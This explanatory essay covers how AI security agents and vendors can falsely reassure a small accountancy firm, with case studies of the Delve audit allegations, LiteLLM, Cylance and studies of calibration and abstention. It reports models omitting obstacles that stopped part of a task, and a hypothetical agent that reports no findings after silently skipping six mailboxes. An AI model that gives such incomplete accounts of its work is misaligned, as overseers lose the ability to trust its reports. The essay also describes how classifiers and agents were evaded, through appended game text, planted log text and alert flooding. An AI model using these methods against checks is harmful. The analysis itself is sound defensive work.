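According to government advice quoted by DIGIT, an agent isn't "ready for deployment" if the organization can't understand, monitor or contain what it does. The example firm can do none of these alone, so it depends on the vendor. It makes sense for the vendor's analysts to handle technical approvals. They should see the original log entries beside the agent's explanation, with clear markings on any text an outsider could have written.

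The office manager knows some things the vendor doesn't, such as whether the tax partner is in Brazil this week, whether the firm has just changed its payroll company and whether anyone asked for client emails to go to an outside address. A useful request would contain one of those questions and leave the technical decision to the vendor. The manager could find the answer by phoning the partner, whose reply doesn't pass through the log, the agent or anything else the intruder can write in.

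## False reassurance

Planted text can make the example firm's monthly report wrong, but the office manager can also trust a wrong report that no attacker has touched. False reassurance is a rise in a buyer's confidence that the evidence does not justify. The evidence is the checks that a person or program actually carried out, as a competent person would interpret them. An office manager who trusts a convincing certificate may be acting sensibly, but is still falsely reassured if nobody did the testing it certifies.

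The earlier example of a quiet year gives a rough measure of false reassurance. One year without a breach raises the probability that the firm has a good vendor from 50% to about 53%. If the office manager becomes 90% sure, the evidence justifies about 3 points of that 40-point rise, and the other 37 are false reassurance.

Not every failure of protection involves false reassurance. If a manager believes a vendor's accurate claim that its product catches 90% of attacks, an attack that gets through is an ordinary miss, because the manager already expected one in ten to succeed. Similarly, if independent testers spend a week trying to break in and fail, the firm has good reason to feel safer, even if a criminal gets in a month later through a flaw nobody knew about. A firm can also be falsely reassured without suffering a breach, as when it receives all-clears throughout a year in which its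 monitoring was off.

A vendor can falsely reassure customers without committing fraud, which depends on what the seller knew and intended. For instance, it may sincerely tell them it has replaced all its stolen keys when it has missed one.

The definition is harder to accept when the vendor's report is accurate but the customer reads it carelessly. Suppose page two of the monthly report explains that six of the firm's 40 mailboxes weren't connected, and the office manager reads only "no incidents" on page one. This still counts as false reassurance, and I think it should, because the firm is just as likely to skip a precaution as if the report had been wrong. Whether the vendor is to blame is a separate question, which depends on whether it could expect an office manager to read page two.

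A false statement creates no false reassurance if nobody relies on it. If a vendor's website describes a test that never took place, the claim may well be illegal, but it reassures nobody if no customer reads it. It is harder to classify a purchasing department that ticks a box because a supplier has a certificate, without anyone opening the certificate. Nobody there forms much of a belief, but if the company signs a contract it would otherwise have refused, it has acted as a confident buyer would, and it makes sense to treat that as reliance.

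### Work the tool did not finish

In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported results from its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the tests, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, that had stopped them from doing part of the job. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its programming agent, made these omissions much rarer.

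These are general models, not security products, so the result doesn't show how often a security agent leaves things out. But if a security agent did the same, it would be easy to miss. Suppose the example firm's agent checks all 40 mailboxes every Monday for suspicious forwarding rules. Its permission to read six of them has expired, so it reads 34 and truthfully reports that it found no suspicious rules. If an intruder is in one of the 40 mailboxes, and is equally likely to be in any of them, there is a 15% chance that the agent didn't check that mailbox.

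The Codex result suggests that vendors can reduce the problem cheaply. A vendor could also have an ordinary program count the mailboxes the agent opened, so that the count doesn't depend on the agent's honesty or memory.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of security flaws that AI has found in other people's software. VulnCheck, a security company critical of the results, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By that count, about 4% of the flaws had a fix.

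The count probably understates the repairs somewhat, since a maintainer can fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. Maintainers also need time to deal with new reports. The gap is visible in the ledger, since VulnCheck could count both groups. But a reader who sees only a headline about 5,000 discoveries could conclude that all 5,000 flaws have been fixed.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until the maintainer writes a fix and the customer installs it. Suppose the example firm's vendor sends a quarterly report headed "60 vulnerabilities identified", and the firm's IT provider has installed fixes for 12. The office manager may well read 60 as a measure of how much the vendor did. If a better AI model finds 90 new ones next quarter and the provider again installs fixes for 12, the report will look more impressive, but the number of known, unfixed flaws on the firm's computers will rise from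 48 to 126.

### Delve and the reports that looked alike

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells compliance automation software, mainly to young technology companies that need a SOC 2 report. It advertised AI agents that would get a company ready in days instead of months. In late December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed a few hundred Delve customers, saying that the company had left a spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports public and that the reports were fraudulent. The chief executive, Karun Kaushik, wrote back to customers, "I personally assure you that you are in compliance".

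*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), published on March 19, analyzes the leaked files. DeepDelver is the pseudonym of someone at one of Delve's customers, who worked with people at several others. The post accuses Delve of writing the auditors' conclusions itself and passing them to accounting firms that signed without checking. The author had a grievance, because their employer had lost several sales when buyers looked closely at its security.

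The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, and 493 of them shared a sentence about the customer's security software. This is weaker evidence than the test results, because small technology companies do tend to buy the same software. In 259 of the reports, known as Type II, an auditor tests whether the company's controls worked over a period, here about three months. DeepDelver found the same results in all 259. In every one, the auditor could not test how the company handled security incidents because there had been none, and the sentence recording this was missing the same verb. Every company had also apparently kept its key staff in the same roles and lost no customers.

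Even if only 5% of companies changed anyone in a key role during a three-month period, the chance that none of 259 did would be:

0.95²⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0000017

That probability is less than two in a million, assuming that the companies' staff changes were independent. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had supplied a signature or a description of its business. Others, apparently left over from trial runs, contained verdicts on companies with names like "sdf".

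Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies the claims point by point. Delve wrote that it doesn't issue reports, and that licensed auditors independently test each customer's controls and issue the final reports. It attributed the shared wording to shared standards, and described its pre-filled board minutes and policies as templates for customers to correct.

Shared standards explain why hundreds of companies would list the same controls, but not why hundreds of tests would have the same outcome and the same missing verb. Delve's better defense is that the leaked files were drafts, so the auditors could have done real tests and rewritten the results before signing. DeepDelver compared drafts with signed reports for two named companies, found that the text differed only in the signature, and wrote that the same was true of the rest. The comparison is strong evidence against the defense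 for those two companies, but it doesn't establish what happened with the hundreds of others. Someone with access to the auditors' working papers could settle that fairly quickly.

DeepDelver's account also shows how false reassurance passes from one company to the next. Delve let its customers publish a trust page, a public list of their security measures, before they had done any work. The page for DeepDelver's company listed a penetration test and practice runs at recovering lost data, neither of which took place. Later, Delve's AI answered about 70% of the questions in buyers' security questionnaires, using the template policies, and its answers included the same penetration test. Staff at DeepDelver's company noticed but kept quiet because they wanted the sales, so the company's customers could still believe the false claims on the trust page and in the questionnaires.

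Many of those customers never opened the report, according to DeepDelver. Others asked to see the penetration test itself, and those sales stalled. An accountancy practice choosing a vendor would probably be in the first group, since it has nobody who would know to ask for the test.

### Where the case stands

Delve's position shifted over the following two weeks, though it never conceded the main charge. According to Infinity Compliance's timeline, Delve announced on April 3 that a malicious actor had posed as a customer to get at its data. A day later it confirmed that it had parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. Kaushik apologized, acknowledged gaps in how the company had operated while growing fast, and promised a new network of auditors, with free new audits and penetration tests for every customer. That offer isn't an admission that the old audits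 were worthless, since Delve might have made it because customers had stopped believing in them.

At least two lawsuits name Delve. One, in a federal court in Texas, also names LiteLLM's parent company and Mercor, which recruits experts to produce AI training data and lost data after the LiteLLM attack. ComplianceHub.Wiki reported in April that the plaintiffs accuse Delve of fabricating at least 494 reports, and that no court had found any defendant liable. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions a second class action, filed in California on April 21. WeMoral sells software for whistleblowers and so has an interest in the story, but the filing is a matter of record. The allegations in both suits are unproven.

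The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, has been watching firms that use outside software to help produce SOC 2 reports in high volume. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the danger that audits not designed around the particular client will end in identical reports, risk assessments and testing procedures. That is close to the pattern DeepDelver described, and it suggests that the profession doesn't regard identical test results as a harmless effect of shared standards.

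### LiteLLM's certificates

When attackers released the malicious versions of LiteLLM in March 2026, the company's website was advertising a SOC 2 Type II report and a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, to business customers. TechInformed cites TechCrunch's report that Delve had handled the certification. Six days after the attack, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, announced that the company would start over with Vanta, a competitor of Delve's. *LiteLLM + Vanta* doesn't mention Delve, but in it Dholakia promises to find independent auditors.

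The attack does not prove that the certificates were worthless, because an honest auditor could easily have missed the weaknesses in LiteLLM's pipeline. One of the advisers quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) pointed out that a SOC 2 report was never meant as a guarantee of security. If DeepDelver is right, the certificates would have been poor evidence even if the attack had never happened.

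It is also unclear whom LiteLLM's certificates reassured. The Texas plaintiffs contend that LiteLLM used them to convince companies like Mercor that its security was sound. But developers often install a free component like LiteLLM without looking for a certificate. If Mercor's developers did so, nobody there relied on the certificates. A company that bought the paid version after its security team asked for the SOC 2 report would have a much stronger claim that it was misled.

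LiteLLM has since finished the new process. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* refers to validation by an independent auditor but doesn't name the firm. A buyer would want that name, because the dispute over Delve is largely about whether the auditors actually performed the audits.

### The blind spot in Cylance's model

Cylance marketed its endpoint protection on the claim that its machine-learning model could recognize malicious programs nobody had seen before. In 2019, Ashkenazy and Zini of the Australian security company Skylight Cyber reverse-engineered the product and published their findings in *Cylance, I Kill You!* The product was strongly biased toward rating files as safe if they resembled a particular video game, apparently because of an adjustment meant to prevent false alarms.

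Researchers copied text from a game's files onto the end of malicious programs. This didn't change what the programs did, but it changed their classification by Cylance's AI security product from malicious to harmless for all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019, and for nearly 90% of a larger set of 384. Cylance disputed that the trick worked universally and issued a fix within days.

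The Cylance episode shows how a vendor can mislead customers without publishing a false number, though it is too old to indicate the quality of today's products. Cylance could have tested its model on thousands of ordinary malicious files and accurately reported an excellent detection rate. But that rate would have collapsed for files from any attacker who learned about the bypass. Two specialists who had a reason to look found the weakness. Customers had no way to discover it, and it isn't clear that Cylance knew about it either.

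### Whether people relax

These risks depend largely on people becoming less careful when they feel safe. There is reasonable evidence that people rely too much on automated advice, but weaker evidence that protection makes them drop their other precautions.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks and let most of them use an assistant based on an OpenAI model. When asked to write code that encrypts and decrypts a message, 67% of those with the assistant produced a correct answer, compared with 79% of those without it. Overall, the people with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe that their code was secure, which matches the definition of false reassurance above almost exactly. Those who trusted the assistant less and put more work into rewording their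 requests wrote more secure code.

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) found no such clear harm. In the study, 58 students wrote a shopping-list program in C, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant introduced serious security flaws at a rate at most 10% higher than the others. The two studies' results may differ because Perry's participants had to make security decisions, such as which encryption method to use, whereas Sandoval's had an ordinary programming job in which security was incidental. Both studies are small and used models that are now long out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that also gives people less practice in catching the ones that remain.

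An older experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), is closer to the office manager's position. Students monitored the gauges in a simple flight simulator, some with an automated aid that announced events they needed to respond to. When the aid failed to announce an event, those students responded only 59% of the time, although the gauges showed it plainly, because they took the aid's silence to mean that nothing was wrong. Students without the aid responded to 97% of the same events. The office manager is in a harder position than the students, because the firm has nothing like those gauges that the manager can read.

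*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled studies of computer systems that advise clinicians and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

Professionals don't always hand over their judgment, though. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a language model over ten months. The analysts worked in the security operations center of eSentire, which sells managed detection and response. They mostly asked the model to explain unfamiliar commands or improve their writing, and made the important judgments themselves. This is reassuring about the analysts at at least one such service. But the model only answered questions that analysts chose to ask, whereas a security agent that closes alerts removes the analyst from the process. The researchers also worked with the company, and its analysts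 could tell a bad answer from a good one.

The most direct test in security of whether protection makes people less careful is *It's All About the Benjamins* (Christin, Egelman and colleagues, 2011). The researchers offered people small sums to download and run an unknown program at home. Of those who saw the offer, 22% ran the program for one cent and 43% for a dollar. The program recorded what else was on each computer, and people with security software were slightly more likely to have malicious software too. The protection may have made them reckless, but people who have already had an infection are also more likely to install protection, and a survey of computers at one moment can't separate the two explanations.

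*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) describes a much larger experiment. Over 15 months, the researchers sent more than 14,000 employees of one company simulated phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into giving up a password or opening a dangerous file. Some employees who fell for an email saw a training page immediately afterwards, and they became more likely to fall for later ones. The researchers suggested that the page may have made employees think the company was looking after them. That explanation is a guess, but the result came from a randomized comparison, so it is stronger evidence than the survey of home computers.

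In the best-studied case outside computing, bicycle helmets, most studies have not found that protection leads people to take more risks. Esmaeilikia and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*. Eighteen found no support for the idea that cyclists ride more dangerously when they wear helmets, three were mixed, and the two that supported it came from the same laboratory. An accountancy practice could plausibly relax more than a cyclist does, because it can't see attackers the way a cyclist sees traffic, and so its sense of danger depends more on what its vendor reports.

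None of these studies followed small firms before and after they bought protection, so nobody can reliably estimate how much the example firm's staff would relax, but we can still calculate how much it would matter. In the earlier example, joining a shared vendor cut the firm's yearly risk of a breach from 5% to 3%, made up of 1% from the vendor itself and 2% from the firm's underlying risk. If staff carelessness then raised the underlying risk by 26% (the medical figure, used for lack of a better one), the total would be about 3.5%, still well below 5%. The underlying risk would have to roughly double before the firm was worse off than with no vendor.

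That holds only if the product works. If the firm instead paid for monitoring that nobody was doing, and relaxed by the same amount because of it, its risk would rise from 5% to 6.3%.

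## How a tool should report uncertainty

The office manager can't know how safe to feel unless the vendor reports how often its tool is wrong and what the tool didn't check. A headline accuracy figure doesn't provide either, even when it is true.

### What 99% accuracy means

Suppose that detection rules turn 1,000 of the example firm's 3,120 events in January into alerts, and that two of those alerts come from real attacks. Most attacks are attempts that fail anyway, such as a criminal trying a list of stolen passwords, so two a month is compatible with the 5% yearly risk of a breach used earlier. The vendor's tool has a detection rate of 95%, the share of real attacks it flags, and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of harmless alerts it wrongly flags. In an average month:

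| | Real attacks | Harmless alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the alert | 1.9 | 10.0 | 11.9 |
| Tool closes the alert | 0.1 | 988.0 | 988.1 |
| Total | 2 | 998 | 1,000 |

The tool is right about 990 of 1,000 alerts, so the vendor can truthfully call it 99.0% accurate. But a tool that never flags anything would be 99.8% accurate, and only 16% of the alerts this tool flags are real attacks.

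Because attacks are rare, most of a tool's alarms can be false even if it seldom flags harmless activity, as Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The fallacy is ignoring how common something is when interpreting a test for it. Axelsson's example was a small office network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to attacks. Even if a tool catches every attack and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, about 98% are false.

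All-clears, by contrast, are nearly always right, however bad the tool is. About 99.99% of the all-clears in the table are correct, but a tool that never flags anything would miss every attack and still have 99.8% of its all-clears correct.

The firm faces 24 attacks a year at this rate. The chance that the tool misses at least one is:

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71

So a tool whose all-clears are 99.99% correct still has a 71% chance of missing at least one attack within a year. This assumes that missing one attack doesn't make the tool more likely to miss the next. Real misses probably cluster, because a criminal who gets past the tool once will use the same method again. Clustering would leave the average at 1.2 missed attacks a year, but the firm would have more years with no misses and more years with several.

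### Four reasons to be unsure

A tool's finding can be uncertain because the evidence is ambiguous, because the tool didn't have access to all the evidence, because the type of attack is new, or because someone may have tampered with the evidence. Each problem needs a different remedy, so a single confidence score that combines them isn't much use.

The São Paulo login is ambiguous if the IP address belongs to a VPN company and nothing else in the account has changed. An analyst may be able to determine whether the partner logged in, or the office manager can phone the partner to ask.

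Uncertainty about coverage concerns which systems, accounts, hours and attack types the tool actually examined. If the agent couldn't open six of the firm's 40 mailboxes, studying the other 34 more carefully won't reduce this uncertainty. Language models often treat a lack of evidence as a sign of safety. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common designs for a language-model agent on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack. The agents had to search the logs for evidence themselves. Every design wrongly dismissed at least 40.4% of the 225 alerts that the attack had caused. When the searches came back empty, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although an empty search may only mean that the agent looked in the wrong place.

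Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a third can send the case back for more evidence. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. But two detection rules had produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so a program that passed on every alert from those two rules would have missed only 2.2%, with no false alarms. This comparison makes the system's result less impressive and also makes the failures of the first five designs look worse.

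It is harder for a tool to estimate its uncertainty about new kinds of attack. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company modeled on Google's published infrastructure and built a complete detection system for it. The system detected 88% of attacks of the types he had tuned its rules on, but only 17% of attacks of other types. An accountancy practice is very different from Google, so these exact figures won't apply to it. Still, a vendor that quotes a detection rate should state which attacks it tested and whether it had already tuned the product on them.

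An attacker may have written part of the evidence, so the tool should report which facts came from the cloud service and which came from the visitor.

### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and results, so that judgments given at 80% are right about 80% of the time. To measure it, the vendor groups past judgments by stated confidence and counts how many in each group were right. Suppose that specialists recheck 500 of the agent's verdicts:

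| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Number right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 150 | 105 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 300 | 270 | 90% | 5 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of verdicts in each group:

(50 × 0 + 150 × 10 + 300 × 5) / 500 = 6 points

The vendor can correct for this agent's overconfidence by reporting 70% whenever the agent states 80%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the calculation requires only a confidence score and a judgment of whether the answer was right for each case. A vendor whose analysts recheck some of the agent's work already has both for those cases.

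Good calibration is necessary, but it isn't enough. At the example firm, a tool that labels every alert "99.8% likely to be harmless" would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it couldn't tell the two attacks from the other 998 alerts. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point generally, and adds that calibration depends on both the tool and the cases it is used on. A tool that is well calibrated on a bank's alerts may be badly calibrated on an accountancy practice's.

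A calibrated tool can also have a blind spot. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) gives the example of a model that is 80% confident in every answer and right 80% of the time, but whose mistakes all come from confusing minutes with hours. Its calibration error is zero, but anyone who knew about the confusion could predict every mistake. An attacker who found a similar confusion in a security agent could get past the agent every time. The 71% figure does not account for mistakes that cluster in this way.

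A tool can also be consistent without being well calibrated. *From Unreliable to Usable* (2026) makes this distinction in a study of threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and their methods. Canale ran one of Google's smaller Gemini models twice on the same 169 alerts and got identical verdicts, but the model had closed every alert for 17 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages of the system had found.

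Rare mistakes are the hardest to measure. If the example tool's all-clears are wrong about once in 10,000 times, specialists who recheck 1,000 of them have a 90% chance of finding no mistakes. They would probably find none even if the tool were several times worse. A vendor therefore can't establish how often its tool misses attacks by sampling closed alerts, and needs to test the tool on known attacks.

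### How well language models know when they are wrong

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly show that AI models are overconfident in security tasks. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) tested three models by having them write code and then state how likely it was to be secure. In 17 to 38% of cases, depending on the model, the code was insecure although the model was at least 80% confident that it was secure. When the models had to fix flaws in real software projects, this happened in 70 to 83% of cases. Two of the three models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old.

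*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) reported that showing models worked examples made their calibration worse, and that further training on the task usually did too. The worst result was a calibration error of 0.91 out of a possible 1, from a model that had been given this training. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), which wasn't about security, found that overconfidence grew as questions got harder. If security agents behave similarly, their confidence is least reliable on subtle attacks.

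Some current models overstate their conclusions much less often than others. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) tested models that investigate a case and decide when to close it. Gemini 3.8 Flash overstated its conclusions in 55% of 64 cases, while GPT-6 Sol did so in 5%. The researchers used GPT-6 Sol as a teacher for their own models, so their scoring may favor its style. Even so, the gap is large enough that a buyer should care which model a vendor uses.

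The most relevant measurement comes from CrowdStrike, which has an interest in showing that this kind of automation works. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to classify alerts from Windows computers. The model's own confidence was useless, because the model had already reached an answer in its written reasoning before it gave the verdict. They therefore trained a second model to read the reasoning and estimate whether the verdict was right. Without that training, it gave nearly every verdict about the same confidence, so no threshold could separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

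Khanna and colleagues set the threshold of a trained system so that 98% of the alerts it closed as harmless really were harmless, which analysts considered good enough. On alerts from the following week, the figure was 90.8%, so the share of closed alerts that were real attacks had risen from 2% to 9%. Attacks were very common in this data (roughly 60% of the alerts in one sample, judging by the published error rates), so a much smaller share of closed alerts would be attacks at the example firm. But the error rate more than quadrupled within weeks, and a vendor that measures calibration once a year wouldn't notice.

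A simpler system that gave a verdict without written reasoning barely drifted. But it closed only 22% of the harmless alerts, compared with 65% for the more complex system, and would have left analysts with much more work.

### Declining to judge

A tool that detects its own uncertainty can abstain by declining to judge a case and passing it to someone else. *AgentAbstain* (2026) uses a strict definition that would suit security agents, under which an agent abstains only if it ends by explicitly refusing or asking for clarification. Silently stopping partway through doesn't count, and neither does going ahead while expressing doubts. By this standard, an agent that closes the São Paulo alert with the note "probably a VPN" has not abstained.

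When to abstain depends on costs as well as confidence. The standard rule, which Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025) restate in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, is to abstain whenever the expected loss from deciding is greater than the cost of abstaining. Suppose that a missed attack costs the example firm £20,000 on average and that an analyst's review costs £20. The tool should close an alert by itself only if the chance of an attack is below:

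20 / 20,000 = 0.1%

Suppose a missed attack would cost £20,000 and the tool is 99% sure that an alert is harmless. Closing the alert has an expected cost of £200, which is more than it would cost to check, so the tool should pass it on. Most people would take "99% sure" to mean they can stop worrying. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) argues that the confidence scores shown to security analysts usually don't reflect what a mistake would cost.

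A vendor can also get this rule badly wrong in training. Canale trained a small model with a reward that, he later calculated, favored closing an alert whenever the chance of an attack was below 40%. The trained model wrongly closed 43 to 86% of the alerts from unfamiliar attacks, depending on the run, compared with 36% before training. He suspects the reward caused the increase but couldn't confirm it, partly because the model output a confidence of 90% with every answer.

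An abstention is more useful if the agent gives a reason. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes that agents choose the reason from categories such as insufficient evidence or lack of authority, and that organizations track how often each occurs. If the example firm's agent suddenly starts abstaining for lack of evidence, the vendor has probably lost access to something.

### Conformal prediction

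Conformal prediction is a method for deciding when to abstain that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The tool gives a set of possible answers, and the set contains the right one at least, say, 95% of the time. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, describes the standard version, which works like this with 99 past alerts:

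1. The vendor takes 99 alerts whose true answers it knows, and scores how badly the true answer fits each alert according to the model.
2. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and makes the 95th the threshold.
3. For each new alert, the tool keeps every answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

If only "harmless" is left, the tool can close the alert. If both "harmless" and "attack" are left, or neither, it passes the alert to a person. The guarantee holds because the new alert's true answer is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to hundredth among the scores, so it has a 95% chance of ranking in the first 95. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, although a bad model will often leave both answers in the set.

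The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new alert comes from the same mix as the old ones. Attackers break this assumption when they change their behavior. Li altered the features an attacker controls, such as packet count and connection length, in three public collections of network traffic. The 95% guarantee fell to about 84% on one collection, 36% on another and 8% on the third. These changes were random, and a real attacker would choose them more carefully.

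When Li recalibrated on traffic altered in the same way, coverage returned to about 95%. But on one collection, the tool reached that coverage by keeping four or five of the five possible answers on average, which gives an analyst almost no information. Recalibrating this way also requires the vendor to know in advance how attackers will change their traffic. An attacker who could see the model's scores and adapt to them reduced the recalibrated tool's coverage to between 76 and 88%. When the model used only features that attackers can't influence, the guarantee held against all 180 attempted attacks, but accuracy fell by 7 to 14 percentage points.

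The guarantee is also an average over all alerts, so at the example firm a tool that always answers "harmless" would satisfy a 95% guarantee while missing every attack. In Li's tests, the set included the right answer only 48% of the time for one rare type of attack, although the overall figure was near 95%. Using a separate threshold for each kind of answer fixes this. For a 95% guarantee, this requires at least 19 known attacks, which a vendor with many customers should have.

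### Unfamiliar malware

Researchers have used a related method to make malware detectors abstain. A system called Transcend compares each new program with known programs of the class the detector assigned to it. If the detector labels a program harmless, but the program fits that class worse than almost all known harmless programs do, the tool withholds the label. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) explained how the method relates to conformal prediction and introduced a faster successor, Transcendent.

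The results of later tests are mixed. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) compared 16 methods of scoring a detector's confidence on 30 months of Android apps. If a method works, the detector's mistakes should be concentrated among the apps with the lowest confidence scores. With the best method, the 400 lowest-scoring apps each month contained 31% of that month's mistakes, compared with about 12% for 400 apps chosen at random. The other 69% were among apps that the tool would have classified without human review.

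Abstaining made nine of the 16 worse on the apps they still classified, by a standard measure that combines missed malware and false alarms. All four versions of Transcendent improved, by six or seven percentage points. Cavallaro also helped develop Transcendent, but the comparison doesn't look promotional, because the same paper reports that Transcendent's ability to rank its own mistakes decayed faster than that of the detectors it was built on.

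Some methods of rating confidence were wrong most often when they were most confident. One of them measures how far each app is from known examples. About 17% of its most confident verdicts were wrong, roughly twice its overall error rate, probably because malware authors imitate ordinary apps. A tool that abstains only when an app looks unfamiliar will miss malware that imitates ordinary apps well.

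### What the monthly report should contain

A report for someone without expertise should cover what the tool examined, what it didn't examine, what it found and on what evidence, how sure the vendor is, and what the reader should do next. Here is a poor report on January for the example firm:

> Status: PROTECTED. Our AI analyzed 3,120 events with 99% accuracy. Incidents: 0. No action needed.

Every number in it could be true. A better report on the same month might read:

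> We found no confirmed break-in, but we couldn't check the forwarding rules in six of your 40 mailboxes, and we need your help with one sign-in. We checked sign-ins to all 40 accounts and forwarding rules in the other 34 mailboxes for the whole month. Our permission to read the six mailboxes, listed on page 2, ran out on January 9, so if an intruder is forwarding mail from one of them, we wouldn't know. Of 1,000 alerts, our software closed 988 and our analysts read the other 12. Nine of those were harmless, and two were attempts to guess a password, both of which failed according to the cloud service's records. We can't settle the last one, in which someone in São Paulo signed in to a tax partner's account with the right password at 7:50 p.m. on January 20. We ended the session after four minutes and reset the password. Of the last 400 similar sign-ins that we followed up, 360 were harmless.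 In tests, our software wrongly closes about one real attack in 20, which is about one a year at the current rate of attacks on your firm. We need you to ask the partner today whether they signed in at that time. If they didn't, a stranger may have read client emails, and we need you to call us on the number in your contract. We also need your IT provider to renew our permission for the six mailboxes this week.

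The vendor should have raised both problems when they arose, and the monthly report is only meant to catch anything missed earlier. An ordinary program, not the language model, should fill in the counts and dates.

The coverage statement is probably the most valuable part for this reader. The office manager can't judge whether a 95% detection rate is good, but knows the firm has 40 mailboxes and can see that checking 34 leaves some out. The statement also includes the total, without which "We checked 34 mailboxes" would sound complete to anyone who didn't know how many there were.

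Citing evidence lets someone else check a verdict, but it doesn't make the verdict right. In Canale's tests, the models cited only events in the evidence they had received, and they still closed many cases that were attacks. In the better report, a reader can check the claim that the password guesses failed against the cloud service's records, which the person guessing couldn't have written.

### Would a candid report work?

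The office manager is likely to ignore the probabilities, which even experts have trouble with. Axelsson admitted that the effect of rarity had surprised him too. Counts are probably easier to follow than percentages, because "two of the 12 alerts" already takes the base rate into account, while "99% accurate" leaves the reader to account for it. More importantly, a manager who skips every number in the better report will still phone the partner and the IT provider. The vendor has already weighed the probabilities against the consequences, which it is better placed to do than the manager.

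A more serious worry is alert fatigue. Axelsson cited studies of power stations, mills and ships suggesting that most operators completely lose faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false. He noted that nobody had run such experiments in computer security. At the example firm, 84% of flagged alerts would be false, so the office manager would quickly learn to ignore them if the tool sent every one. Specialists can miss real warnings too. *CORTEX* (2025) gives the example of the American retailer Target, which suffered a major breach even though its security products had raised alerts.

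The vendor's analysts should therefore read the flagged alerts and pass on only the questions that the firm alone can answer, perhaps one or two a month. Warnings should also change with the facts. A sentence such as "no product can stop every attack" is true every month, so the manager learns nothing about January from it, just as nobody could learn anything from the 90% confidence that Canale's model attached to every answer. A warning such as "we couldn't check six mailboxes" gives the manager new information, and it disappears from the report once somebody fixes the problem.

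Attackers might also deliberately make the tool unsure. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that carefully altered text can lower a model's stated confidence, and *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes inputs designed to send a case to the wrong decision-maker. But Alkarmi and colleagues prove that a defender who abstains optimally never does worse than one who can't abstain, even against attackers who disguise themselves. Abstention can also deter attackers, because they then need a more convincing disguise, which takes more resources.

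However, their attacker gains only when the tool accepts the disguise, and each abstention counts as the same fixed loss for the defender. A real attacker might want abstentions, because 500 doubtful sign-ins at ten minutes each would take an analyst more than 80 hours, and the malicious one could be among the last reviewed. *Two Can Play That Game* (2018) simulated an attacker who floods a team with alerts this way. Simple rules for calling in extra help let the team recover from the first wave, but the backlog still grew to a worrying size.

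The best protection is to make abstention safe even before a person reviews the alert. While the alert is in the queue, the vendor can end the session and require a new sign-in with the phone check, which takes a real partner a minute and locks out an intruder. The vendor can also treat a sudden rise in doubtful cases as a sign of attack. An attacker could still force the partners to sign in repeatedly all evening on January 31, but that is much better than letting the attacker into a mailbox.

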